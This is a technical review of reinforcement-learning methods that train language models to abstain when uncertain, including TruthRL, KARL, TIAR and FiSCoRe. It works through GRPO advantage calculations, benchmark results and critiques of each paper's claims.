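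Wei and colleagues instead call a group "pro-abstention" if it contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer. The group of eight would be anti-abstention by this definition, yet its abstentions become more likely. During their training run, the share of abstentions rose in the pro-abstention groups and fell in the anti-abstention ones. The formula predicts this fall only if correct answers outnumbered wrong ones in most of the anti-abstention groups.

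In a group with no correct answers, the size of the abstention reward makes no difference as long as it is higher than the reward for a wrong answer. Such a group has only two distinct rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the gap's size. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether abstaining earns 0.5, 0 or −0.9.

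### Training and main results

GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains, so TruthRL prompts the model to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain. With this prompt and no training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 15 per cent of CRAG questions without retrieved documents and on 8 per cent with them.

The training set has only 656 questions, according to Pan and colleagues, who reused it. Wei and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. In the setting with retrieval, each CRAG question came with up to 50 web pages, and the questions from the other three sets came with passages from Wikipedia.

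In the headline result, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with retrieval, the error rate fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent, accuracy rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent, and the abstention rate rose from 7.7 to 24.0 per cent. Correct answers therefore account for about a third of the fall in errors, and abstentions for the rest. Without documents, the error rate fell further, from 44.5 to 16.3 per cent, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 40.1 to 38.7 per cent. It makes sense that accuracy rose only with retrieval, because a model can learn to read documents better, but 656 questions can't teach it many new facts.

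This table gives the averages over all four benchmarks, in per cent. "Prompting" is the untrained model with the same prompt. The R-Tuning models learned to output "I don't know" for questions that the base model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Documents | Base model | Method | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompting | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | −38.7 |
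| No | Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | −1.5 |
| No | Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | −42.0 |
| No | Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 5.7 |
| No | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
| No | Llama-3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | −13.6 |
| No | Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | −26.7 |
| No | Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |
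| Yes | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompting | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | −7.9 |
| Yes | Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 37.7 | 35.6 | 26.7 | 2.1 |
| Yes | Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 | −2.3 |
| Yes | Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 23.1 |
| Yes | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 |
| Yes | Llama-3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | −8.7 |
| Yes | Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
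| Yes | Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |

TruthRL had the highest average truthfulness in all four settings. Compared with prompting, its average accuracy fell in three of them and rose only for Llama with documents. Qwen without documents fell the most, losing nearly a fifth of its correct answers overall and more than half on MuSiQue, where accuracy dropped from 7.9 to 3.6 per cent. The binary reward led to higher accuracy than TruthRL on every benchmark, by 6 to 10 points on average. The same base model can therefore be trained to give some of the correct answers that TruthRL lost.

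In their lay summary of *TruthRL* for ICML, Wei and colleagues suggest that the model becomes better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. The Llama results without documents support this. The error rate fell by 33 points while accuracy fell by only one, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. Precision rose from 38 to 60 per cent. R-Tuning made the same model abstain almost as often, but its precision was 37 per cent, about what random abstention would have produced.

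The model's training on CRAG only partly carried over to harder questions. If it applied the threshold of 0.5 correctly, it would get at least half of its answers right on any benchmark. Llama without documents had a precision of 70 per cent on CRAG, but only 34 per cent on MuSiQue. Truthfulness on MuSiQue was slightly negative in all four settings, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

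Larger models gained less. On CRAG with retrieval, truthfulness rose by 25.5 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but by 10.9 points for a Qwen model with 32 billion, which made fewer errors to begin with.

Wei and colleagues also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. With retrieval, DPO gave Llama an average truthfulness of −10.1. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but the score fell to −2.0 in the fourth. TruthRL scored 25.6, which suggests that sampling from the current model at every step helps, though the methods also differ in other ways.

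### Hard questions and mathematics

Wei and colleagues also looked at the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, even with documents. TruthRL abstained on 84.5 per cent of these and answered the other 15.5 per cent incorrectly. The models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning or with the binary reward were wrong nearly every time.

On the whole CRAG test set, however, TruthRL gave wrong answers to 45 per cent of the questions it did not get right (19.4 out of 43.4). It therefore abstained much more often on questions that no method got right than on the others it missed. One would roughly expect this from the reward, because a question that the model never gets right produces only groups that favour abstaining, while one that it sometimes gets right produces a mixture.

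On CRAG's comparison questions, which name both possible answers and ask, for instance, which is larger, most of TruthRL's improvement over prompting came instead from accuracy, which rose from 49.5 to 68.9 per cent. The error rate fell from 39.8 to 16.5 per cent, while the abstention rate rose only slightly, from 10.7 to 14.6 per cent. There were probably only about a hundred of these questions, so the figures are rough.

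Supervised training on refusals can spill over into mathematics, as Xu and colleagues found with their arithmetic model. The same happened with R-Tuning, which made Llama abstain on 91.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems and get just 2.4 per cent right. TruthRL abstained on 2.7 per cent and got 84.6 per cent right, slightly more than the untrained model's 83.0 per cent. Training TruthRL on CRAG therefore did not damage the model's mathematics, but it did little to teach the model when to abstain there, since it still answered 12.7 per cent of the problems wrongly.

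### Labelling unknown questions in advance

TruthRL normally uses the same reward scheme for every question, whether or not the base model can answer it. Wei and colleagues also tried a separate scheme for questions the base model seemed unable to answer. They sampled 256 responses to each training question from the base model and labelled the question unknown if none was correct. For unknown questions, an abstention earned 1 and any other response earned −1. The other questions kept their usual rewards.

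The labels raised Llama's average truthfulness with documents from 4.5 to 11.7 under the binary reward, but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 under the three-way reward. On CRAG, they lowered truthfulness under the three-way reward from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues attribute the declines to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge boundary moves during training.

Calculating the advantages makes their explanation more specific. If a question labelled unknown produces only wrong answers and abstentions, the new rewards of −1 and 1 give the same advantages as the old rewards of −1 and 0. The label changes the advantages only if the model has since learned to answer the question, in which case it penalises the correct answer. Adding such labels to the three-way reward can therefore only interfere with training. Under the binary reward they are useful, because a group of wrong answers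 and abstentions would otherwise have no effect.

To improve on the fixed reward, Pan and colleagues add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. In the group of eight, $\hat{p}$ is 1/3, which raises each abstention's advantage from +0.30 to +0.63. The added term never reverses the direction of the update, because it is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the change improved the abstention score on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and accuracy on 11 of 24. Each method had only one training run, so this is weak evidence of any improvement.

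### How much to reward an abstention

Wei and colleagues retrained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which put the answering thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. The results are for CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
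| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

TruthRL concludes that a neutral reward is best. But the truthfulness metric itself has a threshold of 0.5, so it favours the reward with the same threshold. Measured by cost-weighted utility, a reward of 0 gives the best of the three models for thresholds from about 0.13 to 0.63, and a reward of 0.5 gives the best one from there to 0.76.

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 had much the effect that the theory predicts. Per 100 questions, the model gave 6.1 fewer correct answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones, so about 63 per cent of the lost answers were correct, which is between the two thresholds. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 1.1 correct answers and 7.5 wrong ones, so only 13 per cent of the lost answers were correct. A model that followed the threshold of 0.25 for a reward of −0.5 would already have abstained on most of these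 questions.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward on two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. Correct answers again earned 1 and wrong answers −1, and each group had eight responses. They added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option to the four-option questions in MedMCQA, which come from medical entrance exams. The columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

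| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

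Both models stopped abstaining at a reward of −0.5. This fits the threshold at that reward, where abstaining is better only if the chance of being right is below 0.25, because even a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Granite abstained on most questions at a reward of 0, where the threshold is slightly above its average accuracy, and on every question at 0.3. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this form of collapse. Qwen is right more often than Granite, and its abstention rate rose more gradually.

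Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. That is too favourable a reading of the Qwen results. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the untrained model, but also 17 fewer correct ones. Its truthfulness score went from 38.1 to 37.7, and the other three rewards produced lower scores. Granite's score did improve with a reward of 0, from −3.8 to 9.0. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

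### Warm-up training and open-ended questions

Mathematics was harder for the method because the untrained Granite model almost never abstained. On the MATH benchmark, where the model writes out its own answer, it abstained on only 0.03 per cent of the problems, so GRPO with an abstention reward of −0.25 had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Training raised accuracy from 46 to 66 per cent, but the abstention rate was zero.

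Jha and colleagues tried to fix this with supervised training before GRPO. In one version they replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers in the MedMCQA training data with "I don't know". In the other they followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong.

The random version did make Granite abstain on MATH. With an abstention reward of −0.5, Granite got 35 per cent of problems right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 39 per cent. Jha and colleagues count this as a success because, compared with the untrained model, errors fell by 28 points while accuracy fell by about 11. GRPO without the warm-up is a tougher comparison. It produced 31 more correct answers per 100 problems than the random version and only 8 more wrong ones, so abstaining was worse overall unless a wrong answer is at least about four times as bad as a correct one is good.

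On MedMCQA, the random warm-up seems to have trained Granite to abstain regardless of whether it could answer correctly. With the warm-up, its precision ranged from 34 to 49 per cent across the six abstention rewards tested, compared with 48 per cent for the untrained model. Without the warm-up, an abstention reward of 0 raised precision to 71 per cent.

The R-Tuning warm-up had the opposite effect on MedMCQA. Granite abstained on 4 to 8 per cent of the questions whether the reward was −0.5 or 0.1, and its accuracy stayed at 46 to 48 per cent. Jha and colleagues say that this warm-up left the model abstaining on about 60 per cent of questions, and that GRPO could not correct this. That does not fit the low abstention rates on MedMCQA, but it may explain the results on MATH, where the abstention rate rose from 5 per cent at a reward of −0.95 to 44 per cent at −0.5 and 96 per cent at 0. Wrong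 answers outnumbered correct ones at all twelve rewards they tried, so the model would always have scored higher on truthfulness by abstaining on every question.

### When the size of the reward makes little difference

In these experiments a higher abstention reward usually led to more abstentions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They retrained TruthRL on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, separately for NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA (another set of factual questions), without documents. Across abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where coverage rose from 38 to 46 per cent as the abstention reward increased, although a higher reward should lower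 coverage.

Qwen2.5-7B was also trained with abstention rewards closer to −1. At exactly −1, where an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further changed little. Coverage also depends on the training data and set-up. In *KARL*, reruns of the fixed three-way reward produced over-cautious models.

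The difference is probably due to how often a model gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Moving the threshold changes the best choice only for questions whose chance of a correct answer is between the old threshold and the new one. Multiple-choice questions often fall in this range, because guessing works some of the time. On questions like those in PopQA, a model may either know the fact or never produce it. If it never produces it, every reward above −1 has the same effect, which would explain the sudden drop between −1 and −0.9.

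This can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that correctly applied the threshold of 0.75 would get at most a quarter of its answers wrong. On NaturalQuestions, all three models that Zhang and colleagues trained with a reward of 0.5 got more than a third wrong.

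## KARL: using the sampled answers to decide when to abstain

KARL is a version of GRPO that rewards or penalises an abstention depending on whether any of the sampled answers to the same question is correct. Cheng Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University released *KARL* in April 2026, after finding that TruthRL's fixed three-way reward could lead a model to abstain on everything. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, sampling eight responses to each. The models answered from memory in at most 64 tokens, without writing out any reasoning.

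### How the fixed reward can lead to constant abstention

Under the fixed reward, abstentions always have a positive advantage in a group with no correct answer. Gao and colleagues measured how common such groups are at the start of training by sampling eight responses per question from both models, on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They ignored groups with no abstentions and groups with only abstentions, since neither directly changes how often the model abstains. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

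The total push towards abstaining in these groups grows until half of the responses are abstentions. If $a$ of the eight responses are abstentions and the rest are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-a)/a}$, so their advantages sum to $\sqrt{a(8-a)}$. This sum is 2.65 for one abstention, 3.46 for two and 4 for four, after which it falls. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, it will probably also start to abstain on questions it could have answered.

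Always abstaining also gets a higher reward than the model's original behaviour. On NaturalQuestions, Llama starts with 38.7 per cent of its responses correct and 55.3 per cent wrong, for an average reward of −0.17, while abstaining on every question gives 0. The model could get a still higher reward by abstaining only on questions it usually gets wrong, but it would have to learn which ones those are.

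Gao and colleagues trained Llama with the fixed reward in batches of 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy fell early in training at all three sizes. With batches of 64, abstention quickly reached 100 per cent and learning stopped, because when all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero. With KARL, accuracy rose about as fast as with the binary reward at every batch size, and the model kept abstaining on some questions.

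A small batch does not cause this collapse by itself. Pan and colleagues trained the same Llama model on CRAG with the fixed reward, using the same batch size (64), learning rate and KL coefficient. Their model still correctly answered 67 per cent of the AbstentionBench questions that have reference answers. But they trained for only 20 steps, compared with about 300 for a full KARL run at that batch size, and their model could write up to 2,048 tokens per response.

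### KARL's reward

If at least one response in the group is correct, each correct response earns 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no response is correct, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. This table compares the resulting advantages with those of the binary and fixed three-way rewards, for the group of eight from the DuBridge question and for a group with no correct answers.

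| Group | Response | Binary | Three-way | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstained | Correct | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| | Abstained | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstained | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Abstained | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

KARL's reward is equivalent to the binary reward when the group contains a correct answer and to TruthRL's three-way reward when it does not. It therefore has the same effect as TruthRL's reward in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse, which are those with no correct answer. When a group contains a correct answer, KARL always penalises abstaining, while TruthRL reinforces it if wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

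### What one correct answer in eight shows

KARL treats a question as known if any sampled answer is correct. If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct response among $G$ is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

The table shows how often a question would count as known with groups of different sizes.

| Chance that a response is correct | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
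|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 100% |

With eight responses, a question the model gets right only 10 per cent of the time counts as known 57 per cent of the time. This protects accuracy because training then discourages abstaining and reinforces the rare correct answer. A single correct response among eight has an advantage of +2.65, so it may become the model's usual answer. Accuracy has room to improve, since the binary reward raised Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 38.7 to 56.3 per cent.

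The same rule permits errors because, more than half the time, it penalises the model for abstaining on a question it gets wrong nine times out of ten. If training doesn't make the correct answer more common, the model will probably still answer that question wrongly after training.

These percentages ignore the size of the advantages, so they make the rule look more lenient than it is. Abstentions get a large positive advantage when no answer is correct, and usually a smaller negative one when one or two answers are correct. Averaged over all possible groups of eight with one to four abstentions, KARL's reward encourages abstaining when the model's attempts are right less than about 22 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for TruthRL. A threshold of 25 per cent would suit someone for whom a wrong answer does a third as much harm as a correct answer does good.

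A group with no correct answers is also weak evidence that the model cannot answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use the same criterion with 16 responses to train models that check their own reasoning. They calculate that after eight failures, the chance of a correct response could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 16 failures the limit is 17 per cent, and after 64 it is under 5 per cent. On GSM8K, their labels for which problems the model could solve were 78.4 per cent accurate with four responses, 84.2 per cent with eight and 89.7 per cent with 16.

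*KARL* reports that Llama, with a group size of four responses, got 32.2 per cent of the questions in NaturalQuestions right and abstained on 56.8 per cent. With eight responses, accuracy was 42.7 per cent and the abstention rate 40.6 per cent. The formula predicts a change in this direction, because a larger group is less likely to miss a correct answer. It also predicts fewer abstentions with 16 responses than with eight, but the results were almost the same, with an accuracy of 41.8 per cent and an abstention rate of 42.2 per cent.

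### The two training stages

KARL also changes the reward during training. In the first half of the run, it uses the binary reward for a random half of the questions and its own reward for the rest. In the second half, it uses its own reward for all questions. Gao and colleagues describe the first half as exploring the model's knowledge and the second as teaching it when to abstain.

Mixing the two rewards in the first stage is equivalent to using KARL's reward throughout and discarding half of the groups that would encourage abstaining. Both rewards produce the same advantages in any group with a correct answer, and the binary reward has no effect in groups without one.

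The next table shows Llama's results on NaturalQuestions when Gao and colleagues varied the stages. The percentages in the first column are the shares of questions with the binary reward in the first stage.

| Training | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL, 0% binary | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| KARL, 25% binary | 42.4 | 35.5 | 22.1 |
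| KARL, 50% binary (standard) | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| KARL, 75% binary | 39.3 | 47.0 | 13.7 |
| KARL, 100% binary | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |
| KARL, no second stage | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |

On NaturalQuestions, KARL's results without binary rewards are close to those of the fixed reward, so most of its advantage there comes from the first stage rather than from its rule about correct answers. The rule made more difference on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where it raised accuracy from 39.0 to 52.7 per cent without the first stage.

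When the first stage used only binary rewards, the model stopped abstaining completely. The second stage could not restore abstention, because the model never sampled an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. The first stage must therefore preserve some abstentions.

Between these extremes, the abstention rate rose from 35.5 to 47.0 per cent as the binary share went from 25 to 75 per cent, although discarding more of the groups that encourage abstaining should lower it. The rate also rose on the other three question-answering sets. *KARL* reports no repeated runs, so this could be chance variation between runs. If so, the argument for exactly 50 per cent is weak.

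The ablation does not support Gao and colleagues' claim that the second stage turns wrong answers into abstentions "without sacrificing accuracy". Compared with the model that never entered the second stage, the standard model gave 14.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 7.9 fewer correct ones. Its accuracy was higher than the untrained model's but 13.6 points below that of the model trained with the binary reward. A later switch to the second stage raised both accuracy and the error rate. Switching after a quarter of the run gave an accuracy of 40.6 per cent and an error rate of 18.5 per cent, while switching after three quarters gave 43.9 and 24.0 per cent.

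The choice of training questions also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that the original model got right about 90 per cent of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5 per cent of the test questions and got 51.0 per cent wrong. Almost every group in that training set would have contained a correct answer, so training did little to encourage abstaining. Training only on questions that the original model got right about 10 per cent of the time worked as well as training on the standard mixture.

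### Results on six test sets

Besides NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and BioASQ, Gao and colleagues tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on two reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The models could write out their reasoning on both reasoning benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones; the rest are abstentions.

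| Model | Test set | Untrained | Binary | Three-way | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| Llama | BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| Llama | ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 18.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
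| Llama | GSM8K | 83.7 / 15.8 | 85.2 / 14.8 | 85.5 / 11.5 | 86.1 / 12.6 |
| Llama | BBH | 64.3 / 33.6 | 63.2 / 36.8 | 53.4 / 18.5 | 62.5 / 26.2 |
| Qwen | NaturalQuestions | 23.0 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 | 64.2 / 35.8 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 |
| Qwen | BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 |
| Qwen | ARC-Challenge | 88.0 / 11.1 | 87.6 / 12.4 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 |
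| Qwen | GSM8K | 89.1 / 10.4 | 91.4 / 8.6 | 88.5 / 8.5 | 90.4 / 9.2 |
| Qwen | BBH | 67.5 / 26.7 | 71.5 / 28.4 | 61.5 / 22.9 | 67.8 / 24.8 |

KARL did best with Llama. It had the highest truthfulness score on five of the six test sets, and on the sixth, GSM8K, it was half a point behind the three-way reward. Its clearest success was on BioASQ, where it gave 18.7 more correct answers per 100 questions than the three-way reward and only 5.5 more wrong ones.

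The Qwen results are much weaker, with KARL having the highest truthfulness only on TriviaQA. On NaturalQuestions it scored 2.1, against 6.8 for the three-way reward, because it gave 14.4 more correct answers per 100 questions but also 19.1 more wrong ones. On BioASQ, ARC-Challenge and BBH, the best alternative beat KARL by at most 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

Gao and colleagues instead rank the methods by Xu and colleagues' reliability score, and claim that KARL scores highest on every question-answering dataset with both models. But in their own results, the three-way reward scores higher than KARL with Qwen on ARC-Challenge (91.1 against 89.4).

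The three-way reward also lowered Llama's accuracy on the reasoning benchmark BBH by 10.9 points, while KARL lowered it by 1.8. On GSM8K, neither method reduced accuracy by more than a point, and each abstained on at most 3 per cent of the problems.

### Why the three-way reward did worse here than in TruthRL

Gao and colleagues call their three-way baseline "TruthRL", but it behaves very differently from the models in *TruthRL* on the same test set. These are the results on NaturalQuestions without retrieved documents.

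| Model | Trained on | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Error rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthRL | CRAG | 43.8 | 25.3 | 30.9 | 12.9 |
| Llama, KARL's rerun | NaturalQuestions | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | CRAG | 23.5 | 51.5 | 25.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen, KARL's rerun | NaturalQuestions | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

The reruns lost many more correct answers, which supports the description of the reward as over-cautious. But they also produced far fewer errors, and their truthfulness was higher with both models, so they did better than the originals by the measure that the three-way reward implies.

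The reward values are the same, so the difference must come from the rest of the set-up. Gao and colleagues trained on about 29 times as many questions, drawn from the same source as the test. They also did not let the model reason in writing before it answered. Any of these could have changed how often the model abstained. The comparison between KARL and the three-way reward is fair within their set-up, but it does not show that KARL would beat TruthRL in its original set-up.

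### TIAR: adjusting the advantage of abstaining

Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting (TIAR), which Pan and colleagues released in May 2026, adds the term $\lambda(1-2\hat p)$ to TruthRL's abstention advantages. Here $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are correct, whereas KARL checks only whether the group has any correct answers. The strength $\lambda$ is normally 1, and $1-2\hat p$ is the expected loss that the model avoids by abstaining, minus the expected gain it gives up.

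Pan and colleagues point out that using $1-2\hat p$ as the reward for abstaining, which might seem simpler, would also change the group's mean and standard deviation, and so the advantages of the other responses. In the group of eight from the DuBridge question, for example, the reward for abstaining would become 1/3.

| Response | Fixed reward | $1-2\hat p$ as the reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
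| Correct | +1.51 | +1.35 | +1.51 |
| Abstained | +0.30 | +0.58 | +0.63 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.90 |

Changing the reward weakens the signal for the correct answer on hard questions where correct answers are rare, while TIAR leaves that signal unchanged. When Pan and colleagues tried the simpler version, average accuracy on AbstentionBench fell from 67.1 to 66.3 per cent, a small drop from a single run.

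TIAR and KARL treat groups with no correct answer in opposite ways. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, TIAR raises each abstention's advantage from +1.73 to +2.73, whereas KARL's first stage discards half of all groups with no correct answer. If these groups cause constant abstention, as Gao and colleagues argue, TIAR should make the problem worse. Pan and colleagues did not see constant abstention in their experiment, but 20 training steps may be too few for it to appear.

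The main measure is abstention F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Averaged over AbstentionBench, TIAR with Llama had an abstention F1 of 71.9. Its accuracy was 72.6 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for the fixed reward. In the earlier test of the simpler version, however, the fixed reward had an F1 of 72.5, higher than TIAR's. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of averages.

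The paper also claims that TIAR has the best F1 in five of the benchmark's six categories. Its detailed results, which cover one dataset per category, do not support this. With Llama, TIAR came first on one dataset and tied for first on another. With Qwen3-8B, it came first on two and tied for first on one, but had the lowest score of all five methods on questions with unknown answers.

The results for different values of $\lambda$ suggest that chance plays a large part. At $\lambda = 0.3$, F1 and accuracy were worse than at 0 or 1, and accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, fell from 54 to 37 per cent. Nothing in the formula explains why a small adjustment should do more damage than a large one. The grader, an 8-billion-parameter model, adds further noise because it agrees with human labels on abstention only 82.3 per cent of the time.

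### FiSCoRe: rewarding agreement between answers

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, estimate the model's confidence from how often its answers agree. In their method, FiSCoRe, the model gives a short answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. The model responds to each question ten times. A separate language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other.

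The confidence reward for a response whose answer is in cluster $C$ is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |C| \ge 5 \text{ and the model is "sure",} \\ 1 & \text{if } |C| < 5 \text{ and the model is "unsure",} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An answer that appears in at least half of the responses should therefore come with "sure", and any other answer with "unsure". Two responses to the same question can have different labels, whereas KARL's rule classifies the whole question as known or unknown.

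This reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so An and Xu add a second reward for matching the reference answer, with four times the weight. A third reward is for following the output format. Without the accuracy reward, the model abstained on almost everything. It could earn the full confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and labelling them all "unsure".

An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ParaRel questions and averaged the results over three runs. Their score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering the questions that the model got right before training and one for abstaining on those it got wrong. The table includes R-Tuning and a version of GRPO that labels each question as known or unknown based on how varied the answers are overall.

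| Test set | Llama: R-Tuning | Question-level GRPO | FiSCoRe | Qwen: R-Tuning | Question-level GRPO | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 79.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| NaturalQuestions | 43.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 55.3 | 66.8 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 39.5 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 48.3 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

R-Tuning did better on ParaRel, the source of the training questions, but FiSCoRe did better on every other set. FiSCoRe's advantage over question-level GRPO suggests that judging each answer separately helps, though part of that advantage may come from FiSCoRe's accuracy reward.

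The score leaves out questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model gets right. This matters on ParaRel, where Llama's accuracy rose from 48.8 to 59.4 per cent. But on NaturalQuestions, accuracy fell from 37.1 to 21.7 per cent, so the model discarded many correct answers. Answering with FiSCoRe also takes three to four times as long as ordinary prompting, because the model writes an answer even when it then abstains.

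### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement is a poor guide when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Suppose six of ten responses to the DuBridge question are "Music", two are "Physics" and the other two are different wrong answers. Suppose also that the model is "sure" of each kind of answer as often as it is "unsure". With An and Xu's weights, the advantages are as follows.

| Answer | Number | "Sure" | "Unsure" |
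|---|---|---|---|
| Music (wrong) | 6 | −0.18 | −0.78 |
| Physics (correct) | 2 | +1.61 | +2.21 |
| Other wrong answers | 2 | −0.78 | −0.18 |

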